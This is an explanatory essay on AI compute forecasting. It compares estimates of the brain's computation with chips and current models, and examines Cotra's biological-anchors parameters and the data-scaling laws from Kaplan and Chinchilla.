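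The brain runs at about 310 kelvins on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

- minimum energy per bit: 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 = about 3e-21 joules
- maximum erasures: 20 ÷ 3e-21 = about 7e21 bits per second

Perhaps 40 percent of the brain's 20 watts goes to keeping cells alive, but this hardly matters when the estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

If the brain performed ordinary FLOPs, we could convert this limit to FLOP/s by dividing it by the number of bits each FLOP erases. An 8-bit multiplication takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits. The ceiling would then be 7e21 ÷ 8, or about 1e21 FLOP/s. Present multiplier circuits also erase their intermediate results, about 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the ceiling to about 1e19 FLOP/s.

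However, the brain might compute in a way that erases very little. A machine can make multiplication reversible by keeping one of the inputs, as long as it is not zero, and in theory any computation has a reversible version. Even a hard problem may need no erasure. For example, factoring the product of two primes needs none in principle, because the product has only one pair of prime factors, yet a computer may need a vast number of FLOPs to find them. A limit on erasures therefore limits the FLOP/s needed to match the brain only if each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average and one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation.

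Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted, Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, expected both claims to hold. Riedel pointed out that perception discards a huge amount of information. Trillions of photons enter the eye, but the brain may only need to work out from them whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or the right. Christiano was less sure that erasure is the natural way to compute. He said that if evolution found useful reversible operations, brains may have relied on them from the start.

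Carlsmith finds the evidence from the brain's hardware stronger. A computer can avoid the energy loss from erasing bits only if it wastes almost no energy in other ways, and the brain seems to waste a lot. A single spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. The brain is also warm and noisy, and it moves many of its signals by diffusion, which cannot run in reverse. Its cells get their energy from ATP molecules, and together they can use at most about 2e20 of them per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. That would limit the brain to about 2e19 FLOP/s, without using Landauer's principle. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, still thinks it possible that some nearly reversible processes contribute to the brain's computation.

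Even if every assumption holds, the result is only an upper bound, because a machine can use far more energy than the minimum. The V100 graphics chip draws 300 watts. At room temperature, that much power is enough for about 1e23 bit erasures per second, a billion times the number of FLOPs the chip performs per second. A brain as inefficient as a V100 would perform only about 7e12 FLOP/s on its 20 watts. The limit method therefore gives a reason to doubt estimates above roughly 1e21 FLOP/s, but it doesn't help in choosing between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

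### Comparing signal traffic

Computers have to move information as well as process it, and a processor that is waiting for data does nothing useful. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) argues that the brain's communication is easier to estimate than its computation, because spikes seem to carry most of its long-distance signals. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. Engineers measure it by timing how fast a supercomputer can search a large random network of points, following every link (or "edge") between them. In the brain, the points are neurons, the links are synapses, and each spike that arrives at a synapse counts as one traversal. AI Impacts multiplied 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second:

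- low: 1.8e14 × 0.1 = 1.8e13 TEPS
- high: 3.2e14 × 2 = 6.4e14 TEPS

In 2014 the fastest computer on this test, Sequoia, reached 2.3e13 TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range.

To convert traffic into computation, AI Impacts compared the two in eight top supercomputers and found about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. If brains have the same ratio, they perform the equivalent of 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. But engineers chose that ratio under different constraints from evolution, and they have changed it over time. The networks also differ, since each point in the TEPS test has 32 links on average, compared with several thousand for a neuron. The TEPS figure is more useful without the conversion, as a rough minimum for the traffic that a computer must handle to simulate every neuron and spike.

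Christiano estimated the brain's traffic in bytes and compared it with the V100's. Carlsmith reports the comparison without having checked it, and adds the figures for memory:

| | V100 | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Short-distance traffic, bytes per second | 1e12 | 1e11 |
| Long-distance traffic, bytes per second | 3e11 | 1e9 |
| Memory, bytes | 3e10 | 1e14 to 1e15, at about one byte per synapse |

The V100 carries more traffic than the brain over both distances. If evolution was about as good at computation as at communication, relative to human engineers, the brain should perform no more than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s. Comparing memory gives a much higher estimate, because it would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to hold as much as the brain, and together they would perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s. The estimates therefore differ by a factor of at least 3,000 depending on which of the chip's features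 one matches to the brain, and Carlsmith puts little weight on this method.

### Carlsmith's overall estimate

Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and he put the chance that more than 1e21 is needed at less than 10 percent. He gave more detailed probabilities for the FLOP/s needed to run a specific kind of model, one that matches the brain's abilities and has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain.

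| FLOP/s needed for such a model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 1e13 | about 15% |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | about 30% |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | about 30% |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | about 20% |
| More than 1e21 | about 5% |

These numbers give a 55 percent chance that the model needs more than 1e15 FLOP/s and a 25 percent chance that it needs more than 1e17. The 55 percent figure is compatible with his main conclusion, which allows any program, including one that replaces whole groups of neurons with something simpler. Using 1e17 instead of 1e15 would raise Cotra's training requirement by more than three orders of magnitude.

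### How independent are the methods?

Several of the methods give results near 1e15 or 1e16 FLOP/s, but this agreement is strong confirmation only if their errors are independent. If four estimates each have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude when the errors are independent. When each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.79, and adding more equally correlated estimates cannot bring it below 0.71.

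The TEPS estimate and the mechanistic estimate both begin by multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate. If neurons fire ten times as often as researchers think, both estimates are ten times too low, and they still agree. Comparing them therefore tests only the number of FLOP assigned to each spike at a synapse, which is in effect 500 to 600 in the TEPS method and 1 to 100 for synaptic transmission in Carlsmith's estimate.

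The visual cortex estimate uses different data, but its guessed inputs can vary so widely that it could hardly have contradicted the mechanistic range. Someone who already has a range in mind can also unintentionally choose guesses that reproduce it. Carlsmith concludes from this estimate only that the mechanistic range is probably not far too low.

Some of the same people also contributed to more than one method. Dario Amodei suggested arguments for both the mechanistic and the functional method, while Christiano supplied the traffic figures and the argument about ATP. Carlsmith had the impression that experts who favour simple models of one part of the brain tend to favour them for other parts too, so a mistaken preference for simple models would affect many inputs at once. He also thinks his way of finding interviewees may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

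High estimates can also share errors. Networks that imitate cortical neurons and networks that imitate ganglion cells both give high estimates. Neurons may be more complex than simple models assume, or deep networks may just be an inefficient way to imitate them. The energy argument is the most independent of the four methods, but its upper limit is millions of times higher than 1e15 FLOP/s, so it does little to confirm that estimate.

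### The brain and a current AI chip

Rubin, NVIDIA's current AI chip, is faster than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips has a peak speed of 1.6e20 FLOP/s using 16-bit numbers, or 4e15 FLOP/s per chip. Each chip's share of the site's power is 2,500 watts. With 4-bit numbers, which are much less precise, each chip reaches 5e16 FLOP/s when running a trained model.

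At 16 bits, one Rubin is therefore four times as fast as a brain that performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s, but it needs 125 times as much power. Which of them uses energy more efficiently depends on the estimate for the brain:

| Brain's computation | Brain's energy per FLOP | Compared with Rubin's 6e-13 joules |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 2e-12 joules | about 3 times as much |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 2e-14 joules | about 30 times less |
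| 1e17 FLOP/s | 2e-16 joules | about 3,000 times less |

Only the brain's 20-watt power use is measured, so its efficiency, which people often cite as a fact about biology, depends on an estimate of its compute. Within Carlsmith's range for that estimate, the brain could be anywhere from somewhat less efficient than the chip to thousands of times more efficient.

Peak speed also overstates how easily one chip could match a brain. Carlsmith leaves out wasted multiplications by zero and assumes that memory and communication never slow the processor. Wccftech's *Nvidia Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists 288 gigabytes of memory for a Rubin chip. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's connections would take about 350 to 3,500 of these chips, which would draw roughly 1 to 9 megawatts.

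That is well within the size of one large data centre, but the hardware would also need a trained model to run, and training a model takes far more computation than running it once. ResNet-152, an image classifier from the 2010s, uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 1e19 FLOP, enough to classify a billion pictures.

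## Compute per unit of experience

The brain estimates are speeds in FLOP/s, but the compute needed to train a model depends on F, the computation it uses per subjective second of experience.

### The subjective second

For a language model, a subjective second is the time it takes to process the three or four words that a person reads in one second. Language models read tokens, and an English word averages about 1.33 tokens, the rate used in *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* That makes four or five tokens per subjective second, and five is a convenient round number:

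**F = FLOP per token × 5 tokens per subjective second**

Neither factor depends on the hardware. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, available to download since August 2025, performs about 1e10 FLOP per token, so at five tokens per subjective second its F is about 5e10. At the 3,000 tokens per second advertised by the chip maker Cerebras, the model performs 3e13 FLOP/s and gets through 600 subjective seconds every second, which is again 5e10 FLOP per subjective second. On a machine that ran it at five tokens per second, it would perform 5e10 FLOP/s and get through one subjective second every second, so F would be the same.

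Speed does not change F, but it affects how long training takes. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a matrix multiplication that makes good use of a chip takes at least 100 microseconds, and that a typical language model performs about 200 of them in sequence for each token. That limits the model to about 50 tokens, or 10 subjective seconds, per second. A single data point that required 1e9 subjective seconds, the longest case in Cotra's range, would take about three years to produce. For this reason, Cotra expected that training on very long tasks would need a model that runs thousands of times per second.

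### From the brain to the model

Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s. Using it directly as F would imply that a human-level program needs 1e15 FLOP per subjective second whether it is built with the methods of 1980 or those of 2020, as if forty years of research had made programs no more efficient. Cotra therefore needed a conversion factor for the methods of her own time.

Cotra explained how she chose this figure in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP. She started with the brain's compute and lowered it by about one order of magnitude, because a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does. She then raised it by about two, because things that people design tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than things that evolved. The result was 1e16, one order of magnitude above the brain. These were intuitive judgements,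 and she also added two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation of her estimate.

The evidence about human design came from Paul Christiano, who had compared devices with their natural counterparts:

| Device | Counterpart | Measure | Device compared with nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | kidney | energy use | about 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | heart | energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
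| Solar panel | leaf | share of sunlight converted | about 10 times better |
| Solar panel | leaf | time to repay the energy spent on making it | about 10,000 times worse |
| V100 chip | brain | FLOP per joule | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Light sensor | eye | overall performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |

Most of these calculations are rough. A dialysis machine, for instance, draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, an average of 170 watts, while Christiano guessed that kidneys use about half a watt. He concluded that human-made devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their natural counterparts to do the same job. The gap was smaller and more consistent than he had expected.

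### Does the comparison support a factor of ten?

The result depends heavily on the measure used. The solar panel alone ranges from 10 times better than a leaf to 10,000 times worse. That range spans five orders of magnitude, while Cotra's entire adjustment is one order of magnitude.

A larger problem is that the table mostly measures energy, while F counts operations. A chip that uses less energy per FLOP reduces the energy needed to run a model, but not the number of FLOP the model performs. The comparison bears on F only if human designers lag behind evolution by about the same amount in algorithms as in pumps and solar panels. They might, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to work on each problem and engineers have had decades, and this difference in effort might matter more than the nature of the problem. But half a dozen hand-picked examples cannot establish such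 a rule. The example closest to AI, the V100, is also partly circular, because Christiano calculated the brain's efficiency by assuming that it performs up to 1e15 FLOP/s.

David Schneider-Joseph raised another objection in 2026, which Scott Alexander shared on his blog in *Open Thread 422*. The factor of ten was meant to describe the algorithms of 2020, but most of the comparisons, such as the one involving dialysis machines, have little to do with the state of machine learning that year and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Chips are the exception, since Christiano estimated that they gained about three orders of magnitude in energy efficiency between 2000 and the V100. But they improved much faster than most of the other devices, which is evidence against a common gap that closes at the same rate for all of them.

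A better test compares a network with a brain on the same task. Cotra loosely compared AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, with a bee, judging that it used about as much computation as a bee's brain and was about as sophisticated. Alexander asked in *Biological Anchors* (2022) what this could mean, since bees and AlphaStar perform different tasks.

Eleni Shor, in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, looked for a task that researchers had given to both bees and machine learning models. In a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, bees entered a maze, saw a picture, and chose among four others, one of which belonged to the same category, such as landscapes or plant stems. They chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55 percent with five choices. A 2019 network by Lee and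 colleagues scored 73 percent on a similar five-choice test with small images.

The network used about 2e7 FLOP per picture. Shor estimated the bee's computation from its 1 million neurons and 1 billion synapses, using Carlsmith's figures for each:

1. The whole brain performs about 1.3e10 FLOP/s.
2. The parts that handle vision and learning make up about a third of the brain, which gives 4e9 FLOP/s.
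3. At five seconds per choice, the bee uses 2e10 FLOP per picture.

The network therefore needed about 1,000 times less computation than the bee. Cotra's adjustment instead assumes that a network needs more computation than a brain.

The comparison favours the network, as Shor acknowledges. Researchers built the network for this one task, whereas a bee uses the same brain regions for many other tasks. The bees had also practised only matching identical pictures, and they transferred the skill to categories without further training. The five-second figure is a guess. Rohin Shah, who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, guessed in a reply that a fairer comparison would shrink the factor about 50-fold, so that a transformative model would need 20 times less computation than a human brain.

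Replacing Cotra's upward adjustment of 10 times with Shah's downward adjustment of 20 times would make F 200 times smaller. With α at 0.8, her training estimate would be about 14,000 times smaller, because the number of parameters falls along with F. One insect and one task are too little evidence to justify so large a change, but they are at least as relevant as the example of a dialysis machine. The evidence does not settle whether the adjustment should be upward or downward.

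### From computation to parameters

Cotra used two ratios to derive the number of parameters, P, from F. One is the number of FLOP a network performs per parameter in a forward pass, which is a single run of the network on an input. In typical networks this ratio is between 1 and 100. It is about 2 for simple networks and higher for image networks because they apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture.

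The other ratio is the number of forward passes per subjective second. Cotra expected 0.1 to 10 to be enough, for three reasons:

- A synapse in the brain receives a spike roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second. If parameters are like synapses, a model should use each one about that often.
- People speak about 2.5 words per second and read about 4. A model that processes one token per pass needs a few passes to keep up.
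- People react in about 250 milliseconds, and fighter pilots in about 100. If each pass produces one action, matching them takes 4 to 10 passes per second.

Multiplying the ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. A model with F at 1e16 would therefore have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1e15, but Cotra chose a somewhat smaller number. She reasoned that developers would try to get more computation out of each parameter, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data. She divided F by about 30, or 1.5 orders of magnitude:

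1e16 ÷ 30 = about 3e14 parameters

This is close to the number of synapses in the brain, but nothing in biology fixes the ratio, and engineers can change it by a large factor.

### The same sum for current models

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the language model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and published its size. It has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them, called the active parameters, for any one token. Each active parameter takes about 2 FLOP:

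- 3.2e10 active parameters × 2 FLOP = 6.4e10 FLOP per token
- 6.4e10 × 5 tokens = 3.2e11 FLOP per subjective second

This is about 30,000 times less than 1e16. Other models whose sizes are public are also far below it:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | F | 1e16 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1.8e12 | 6,000 times |
| Llama 3.1 (2024), largest version | 405 billion | 405 billion | 4e12 | 2,500 times |
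| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 billion | 5 billion | 5e10 | 200,000 times |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2e11 | 30,000 times |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, which may be larger. A model with 1e11 active parameters would have an F of 1e12, ten thousand times below Cotra's central value. With 1e12 active parameters, F would still be a thousand times below that value.

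### Explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is that 1e16 was too high. In Cotra's small example, a model with an F of 1e11 fell between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Kimi K2.5's F is only three times higher, and it writes working software. Alexander noted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that by early 2026, AI systems had progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours. Models clearly do not need 1e16 FLOP per subjective second to do a good deal of skilled work.

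Among the models in the table, F is lower in the 2025 and 2026 models than in GPT-3, although they are far more capable. Their extra ability came mainly from more data and better training. None of these models is transformative in Cotra's sense, so 1e16 could still be right if the missing abilities, such as learning on the job for months, need a model of the brain's size. But one would then expect F to be rising towards 1e16 as models improve, and the table doesn't show this.

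Better algorithms explain part of the gap, because Cotra's figure was for the methods of 2020. Alexander's retrospective reports that algorithmic progress has been making training about three times as efficient each year. Over six years, that would reduce total training compute by a factor of about 730. In Cotra's formula, the total rises roughly as F to the power 1.8, so the same reduction corresponds to cutting F by a factor of 39. Her F would fall from 1e16 to about 3e14, which is still 800 times the F of Kimi K2.5.

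Developers also have a commercial reason to keep F low. They pay for training once but for running the model every time someone uses it, so it makes sense to train a smaller model on more data. Moonshot trained the base version of Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read without a break. A brain has far less experience to learn from, and may make up for it by using more computation per second. On this reading, a low F does not mean that training takes little compute, because the larger amount of data offsets much of the reduction in F.

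Comparing a text model with a whole brain is also uneven, because the brain uses its 1e15 FLOP/s for seeing, hearing, moving and running a body as well as for reading. If language and reasoning took a tenth of that, a text model should be compared with 1e14 FLOP/s. Nobody knows the right fraction, just as nobody knows what share of the visual cortex classifies images.

These explanations can all be partly true. Dividing 1e16 by 39 for algorithms and by 10 for the brain's other work would give about 2.6e13, which is 80 times the F of Kimi K2.5. A preference for small models trained on a lot of data could account for much of the remaining gap. The gap is therefore strong evidence against treating the brain's computation, with or without Cotra's factor of ten, as a minimum for useful AI, but it does not show that Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is wrong.

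### Models that use few of their parameters

Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 384 blocks of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router picks eight of them, and one further expert processes every token. The computation per token depends on the parameters used for that token, but the machine must store all of them.

This breaks the fixed link between F and P. Cotra knew of the design, and mentioned Google's GShard as an example, but she based her ratio on networks that use every parameter each time:

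| Basis for the ratio | FLOP per parameter per subjective second | P if F is 1e16 | Data needed, compared with Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's choice | 30 | 3e14 | same |
| Language model that uses every parameter | 10 | 1e15 | about 2.6 times |
| Kimi K2.5, total parameters | 0.32 | 3e16 | about 40 times |

The last column assumes that the need for data grows as P^0.8. Whether P should be the total or active parameter count depends on how sparse models learn, which the formula doesn't cover. Counting only active parameters puts Kimi K2.5 in the second row. Taking F from the active parameters and P from the total, without adjusting the scaling law, could overstate the training requirement by a factor of 40.

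### Reasoning before an answer

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Suppose Kimi K2.5 writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then an answer of 100 tokens. It performs 20,100 × 6.4e10, or about 1.3e15 FLOP. Its F depends on how much experience that represents:

| What counts as experience | Subjective seconds | F |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 4,020 | 3.2e11 |
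| Only the answer | 20 | 6.4e13 |
| The time a person would need, if that is one hour | 3,600 | 3.6e11 |

Counting every token fits better with how people think. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* uses a rate of about 260 words per minute for inner speech, or nearly six tokens per second, which is close to reading speed. MIT's *The cost of thinking* reports that a study led by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko found that the kinds of problems that take reasoning models the most processing also take people the longest. This supports treating the hidden tokens as thinking time, though it does not show how many tokens equal a second of human thought.

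The choice need not affect the training estimate if the estimator uses it consistently. If the model gets feedback only on its final answer, counting every token gives an H of 4,020 subjective seconds, and counting only the answer gives 20. F × H is 1.3e15 FLOP either way. But someone who counts only the answer and then derives P from F would overestimate the model's parameter count by a factor of 200, a mistake that counting every token avoids.

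Long reasoning also increases the compute needed for each token. The figure of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, so attention takes about 4 × 126 × 16,384, or 8.3 million, FLOP for every earlier token. After 128,000 tokens this comes to 1.1e12 FLOP, more than the 8e11 FLOP that the parameters take, so the model's F more than doubles over a document of that length.

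### Images and video

We can't use reading speed to estimate how much a model should see in one subjective second. Many models turn a picture into tokens, and the number of tokens depends on the picture's resolution and the model's design. Suppose a picture takes 1,000 tokens and Kimi K2.5 uses 6.4e10 FLOP for each, the same as for a token of text. F would then be 6.4e13 at one picture per second. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, which would raise F to 6.4e14, close to the estimate for the whole brain.

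The same model therefore has an F of 3.2e11 when it reads, and its F could be 2,000 times higher when it watches video. Developers can cut the video figure sharply by skipping frames or merging similar ones, so it depends as much on their engineering choices as on what seeing requires. A forecaster who expects a transformative model to work mainly with text and code can use the reading figure, but one who expects it to control robots needs a separate estimate for vision, which may be much closer to 1e16.

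### Many copies at once

Kimi K2.5 can also divide a job among up to 100 copies of itself. If each copy worked at reading speed, together they would perform 3.2e13 FLOP/s and get through 100 subjective seconds every second, so F would stay at 3.2e11. Cotra's definition of a transformative model already assumes many copies are running, and F needs no adjustment for copies that do separate work.

The case is less clear when all 100 copies attempt the same problem and the system keeps only the best answer. A user gets one person's worth of work for 100 times the computation, so it would be reasonable to put the running compute at 3.2e13 per subjective second of useful work. But in a training estimate, the extra attempts should count toward the amount of experience, because the copies share one set of parameters and deriving P from their combined computation would count those parameters 100 times.

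## How much experience a model of that size needs

The last part of Cotra's formula, K × P^α, turns a model's size into the number of data points it needs. The exponent α sets how quickly the need for data grows as models get larger, and K sets the overall level. With the constants from Cotra's worked example, her central model of 3e14 parameters needs:

1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 = 1,700 × 3.8e11 = about 6.5e14 data points

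This is about two data points per parameter. The ratio falls as models grow because α is below 1. The same constants give a ratio of 27 for a model with 1e9 parameters and about 10 for a model the size of GPT-3.

Multiplying central values does not reproduce Cotra's published medians. For example, if feedback comes about every 32 seconds, her median of 1e31 FLOP implies only about 3e13 data points. She combined a wide distribution for each input, so the values 1,700 and 0.8 illustrate her method but do not summarize her view.

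### How the exponent changed

The best evidence on both constants comes from language models, for which each token is a data point. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports results from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. Their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token, fell smoothly as model size, data and compute increased.

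Their results give two rules for data. To avoid overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training text that don't carry over to other text, a developer needs at least 5,000 × P^0.74 tokens. But to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, a developer should spend most of any increase in compute on a larger model and stop training early. Under the second rule, model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and data as compute to the power 0.27, so α is 0.27 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.37.

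Developers built larger models but hardly increased the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, and DeepMind also used 300 billion tokens to train Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that such models were much too large for their compute. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and analysed the results in three ways. The three analyses gave values of 1.0, 1.04 and 1.17 for Cotra's α, so data should grow at least in proportion to model size.

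They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally reduce it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how much data it was trained on. A model stopped partway through a long schedule performs worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short runs looked less effective than they were. Many of the earlier models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

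DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took the same compute as training Gopher, which had four times as many parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb.

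| Rule | α | Data points for 3e14 parameters | Per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's worked example | 0.8 | 6.5e14 | 2.2 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, to avoid overfitting | 0.74 | 2.6e14 | 0.9 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, best use of compute | 0.37 | 1.9e12 | 0.006 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1 | 6e15 | 20 |

All four rows extrapolate thousands of times beyond the largest models in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own formulas to contradict each other at around 1e12 parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla. They also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, which would push the ratio above 20 tokens per parameter.

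### What the new rule does to Cotra's estimate

With 20 data points per parameter, Cotra's central model needs 6e15, about nine times as many as in her example. If F is 1e16 and each data point takes one subjective second, the training total rises from 6.5e30 to 6e31 FLOP. (Kaplan and colleagues also count about twice as much compute for calculating the adjustments to a model as for running it. Cotra's formula has no separate term for this, so the total triples unless K already includes it.)

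A ninefold increase is not very large by the standards of this estimate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the growth in available compute at 3.6 times a year, which would cover the increase in about 21 months. Cotra had also allowed for the possibility. The blogger nostalgebraist (2022) recalled in a forum discussion of the Chinchilla result that Cotra's distribution gave substantial weight to exponents of 1 or more.

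In the same discussion, nostalgebraist pointed out that Chinchilla makes Cotra's forecast later, even though it showed developers how to get better performance from the same compute, which should bring advanced AI closer. This happens because Cotra fixes the model's size from the brain, and the new rule assigns more data to a model of that size.

Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between size and data, while Cotra needed to know how much data a model of a given size needs to become capable enough. A comment on *two year update on my personal ai timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision of her forecast, adds that the best division changes if getting data takes resources beyond the compute used to train on it. An animal can double its experience only by living twice as long or taking in more each second, so evolution may have favoured large brains that learn from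 little data. A network of the same size might also need far fewer than 20 data points per parameter, if it could learn as brains do.

### Where the 20 comes from

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss with a formula of this kind, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

**loss = E + A ÷ P^a + B ÷ D^b**

E is the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third for seeing too little data. If a and b are equal, the loss for a fixed P × D is lowest when D ÷ P = (B ÷ A)^(1/a). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the case where a is about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A, which gives a best ratio of 2.85^(1/0.35), or about 20.

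The ratio is therefore very sensitive to B. If better text halved B, the best ratio would fall from 20 to less than 3, even with α still at 1. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Epoch AI, cites evidence that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality data. The evidence that data and parameters should grow in proportion is stronger than the evidence for a ratio of 20.

It is also unclear whether either number applies beyond text. Researchers had only fitted these exponents to experiments until Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived the exponent for data from two statistics of language: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context helps to predict the next token. Video and the results of business decisions have different statistics, and reinforcement learning has its own scaling exponents.

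### Why developers now use more data

Many developers now train well past 20 tokens per parameter. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) reports that models such as Llama 3 performed very well with ten times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Developers accept the extra training because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

Training a smaller model on more data can save compute overall if the model processes enough tokens for users. *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022) gives constants for the loss formula. By that fit, a model an eighth of Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss after about 20 trillion tokens, 14 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Training it would take 14 ÷ 8 = 1.75 times as much compute, but each token it processed for users would take an eighth as much. These savings would offset the extra training compute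 after about 4 trillion tokens.

Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is about 480 per active parameter, or about 15 per parameter if the inactive experts are included. Both ratios need adjusting before they can be used in Cotra's formula. Developers choose high ratios to make the model smaller, but Cotra's calculation holds the size fixed. Without an adjustment, multiplying 480 by 3e14 parameters would give 1.4e17 data points.

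### Changing α without changing K

Changing α from 0.8 to 1 without also changing the coefficient of 1,700 would overestimate the data needed. The formula would then give 1,700 × 3e14, or 5.1e17 data points, which is nearly 800 times Cotra's figure instead of nine times. By the same formula, Chinchilla would have needed 1.2e14 tokens, 85 times as many as it was trained on.

K and α should be chosen together. On a graph with logarithmic scales, they describe a straight line through the models that researchers have measured. α is the line's slope, and K is its value at P = 1, a model with a single parameter, which nobody has measured. Changing α while keeping K fixed moves the line away from the measured models, so a forecaster should choose a new K for each α to keep the line passing through them.

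Each line in the table is set to pass through Chinchilla, which has 7e10 parameters and was trained on 1.4e12 tokens. The table then shows how much data a model with 3e14 parameters would need.

| α | Data points if K stays at 1,700 | K that fits Chinchilla | Data points with that K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4e7 | 8e8 | 1.7e13 |
| 0.8 | 6.5e14 | 3,000 | 1.1e15 |
| 1.0 | 5.1e17 | 20 | 6e15 |
| 1.2 | 4e20 | 0.14 | 3e16 |
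| 1.6 | 2.5e26 | 6e-6 | 9e17 |

The range from 0.3 to 1.6 comes from a comment on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by an Epoch AI researcher about how much measured exponents vary. The commenter estimated in their head that the data requirement would range from 1e7 to 1e24 across these exponents. Refitting K narrows the spread from 19 orders of magnitude to fewer than five. Even five is probably too wide, because the researcher considered many of the measurements unreliable and thought α was more than 50 percent likely to be 1.

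Refitting K also reduces the effect of small errors in α. For a model with 3e14 parameters, an error of 0.1 in α changes the total by a factor of 28 if K stays fixed, but by a factor of only 2.3 if K is refitted to Chinchilla.

### Human learning and machine learning

People manage with far less experience than any of these rules would suggest. Besides GPT-3's 3,000 years of reading and AlphaStar's 400,000 years of StarCraft, Cotra cites OpenAI Five, a program that defeated human players at the video game Dota after about 7,000 subjective years of training.

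A person reading five tokens per second without a break would read 5e9 tokens in 32 years. GPT-3 was trained on 60 times as many, and Kimi K2 on about 3,000 times as many. Under the Chinchilla rule, Cotra's central model would need 6e15 tokens, more than a million times the person's total.

The brain's size could explain some of this, since Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens. But if the fit that Nardo quotes holds for much larger models, one with 3e14 parameters would still need about 3.5e11 tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, a quarter of what Chinchilla used. Even an infinitely large model would need about 3.2e11, more than 60 times the reader's 5e9.

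Counting words leaves out most of what people learn from, such as sight, movement and conversation, and a low loss is not the same as skill at a job. Still, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the differences between networks and brains, lists the gap among puzzles with no good answer. The threefold yearly gain in training efficiency does not show whether the gap is closing, because it measures compute rather than data.

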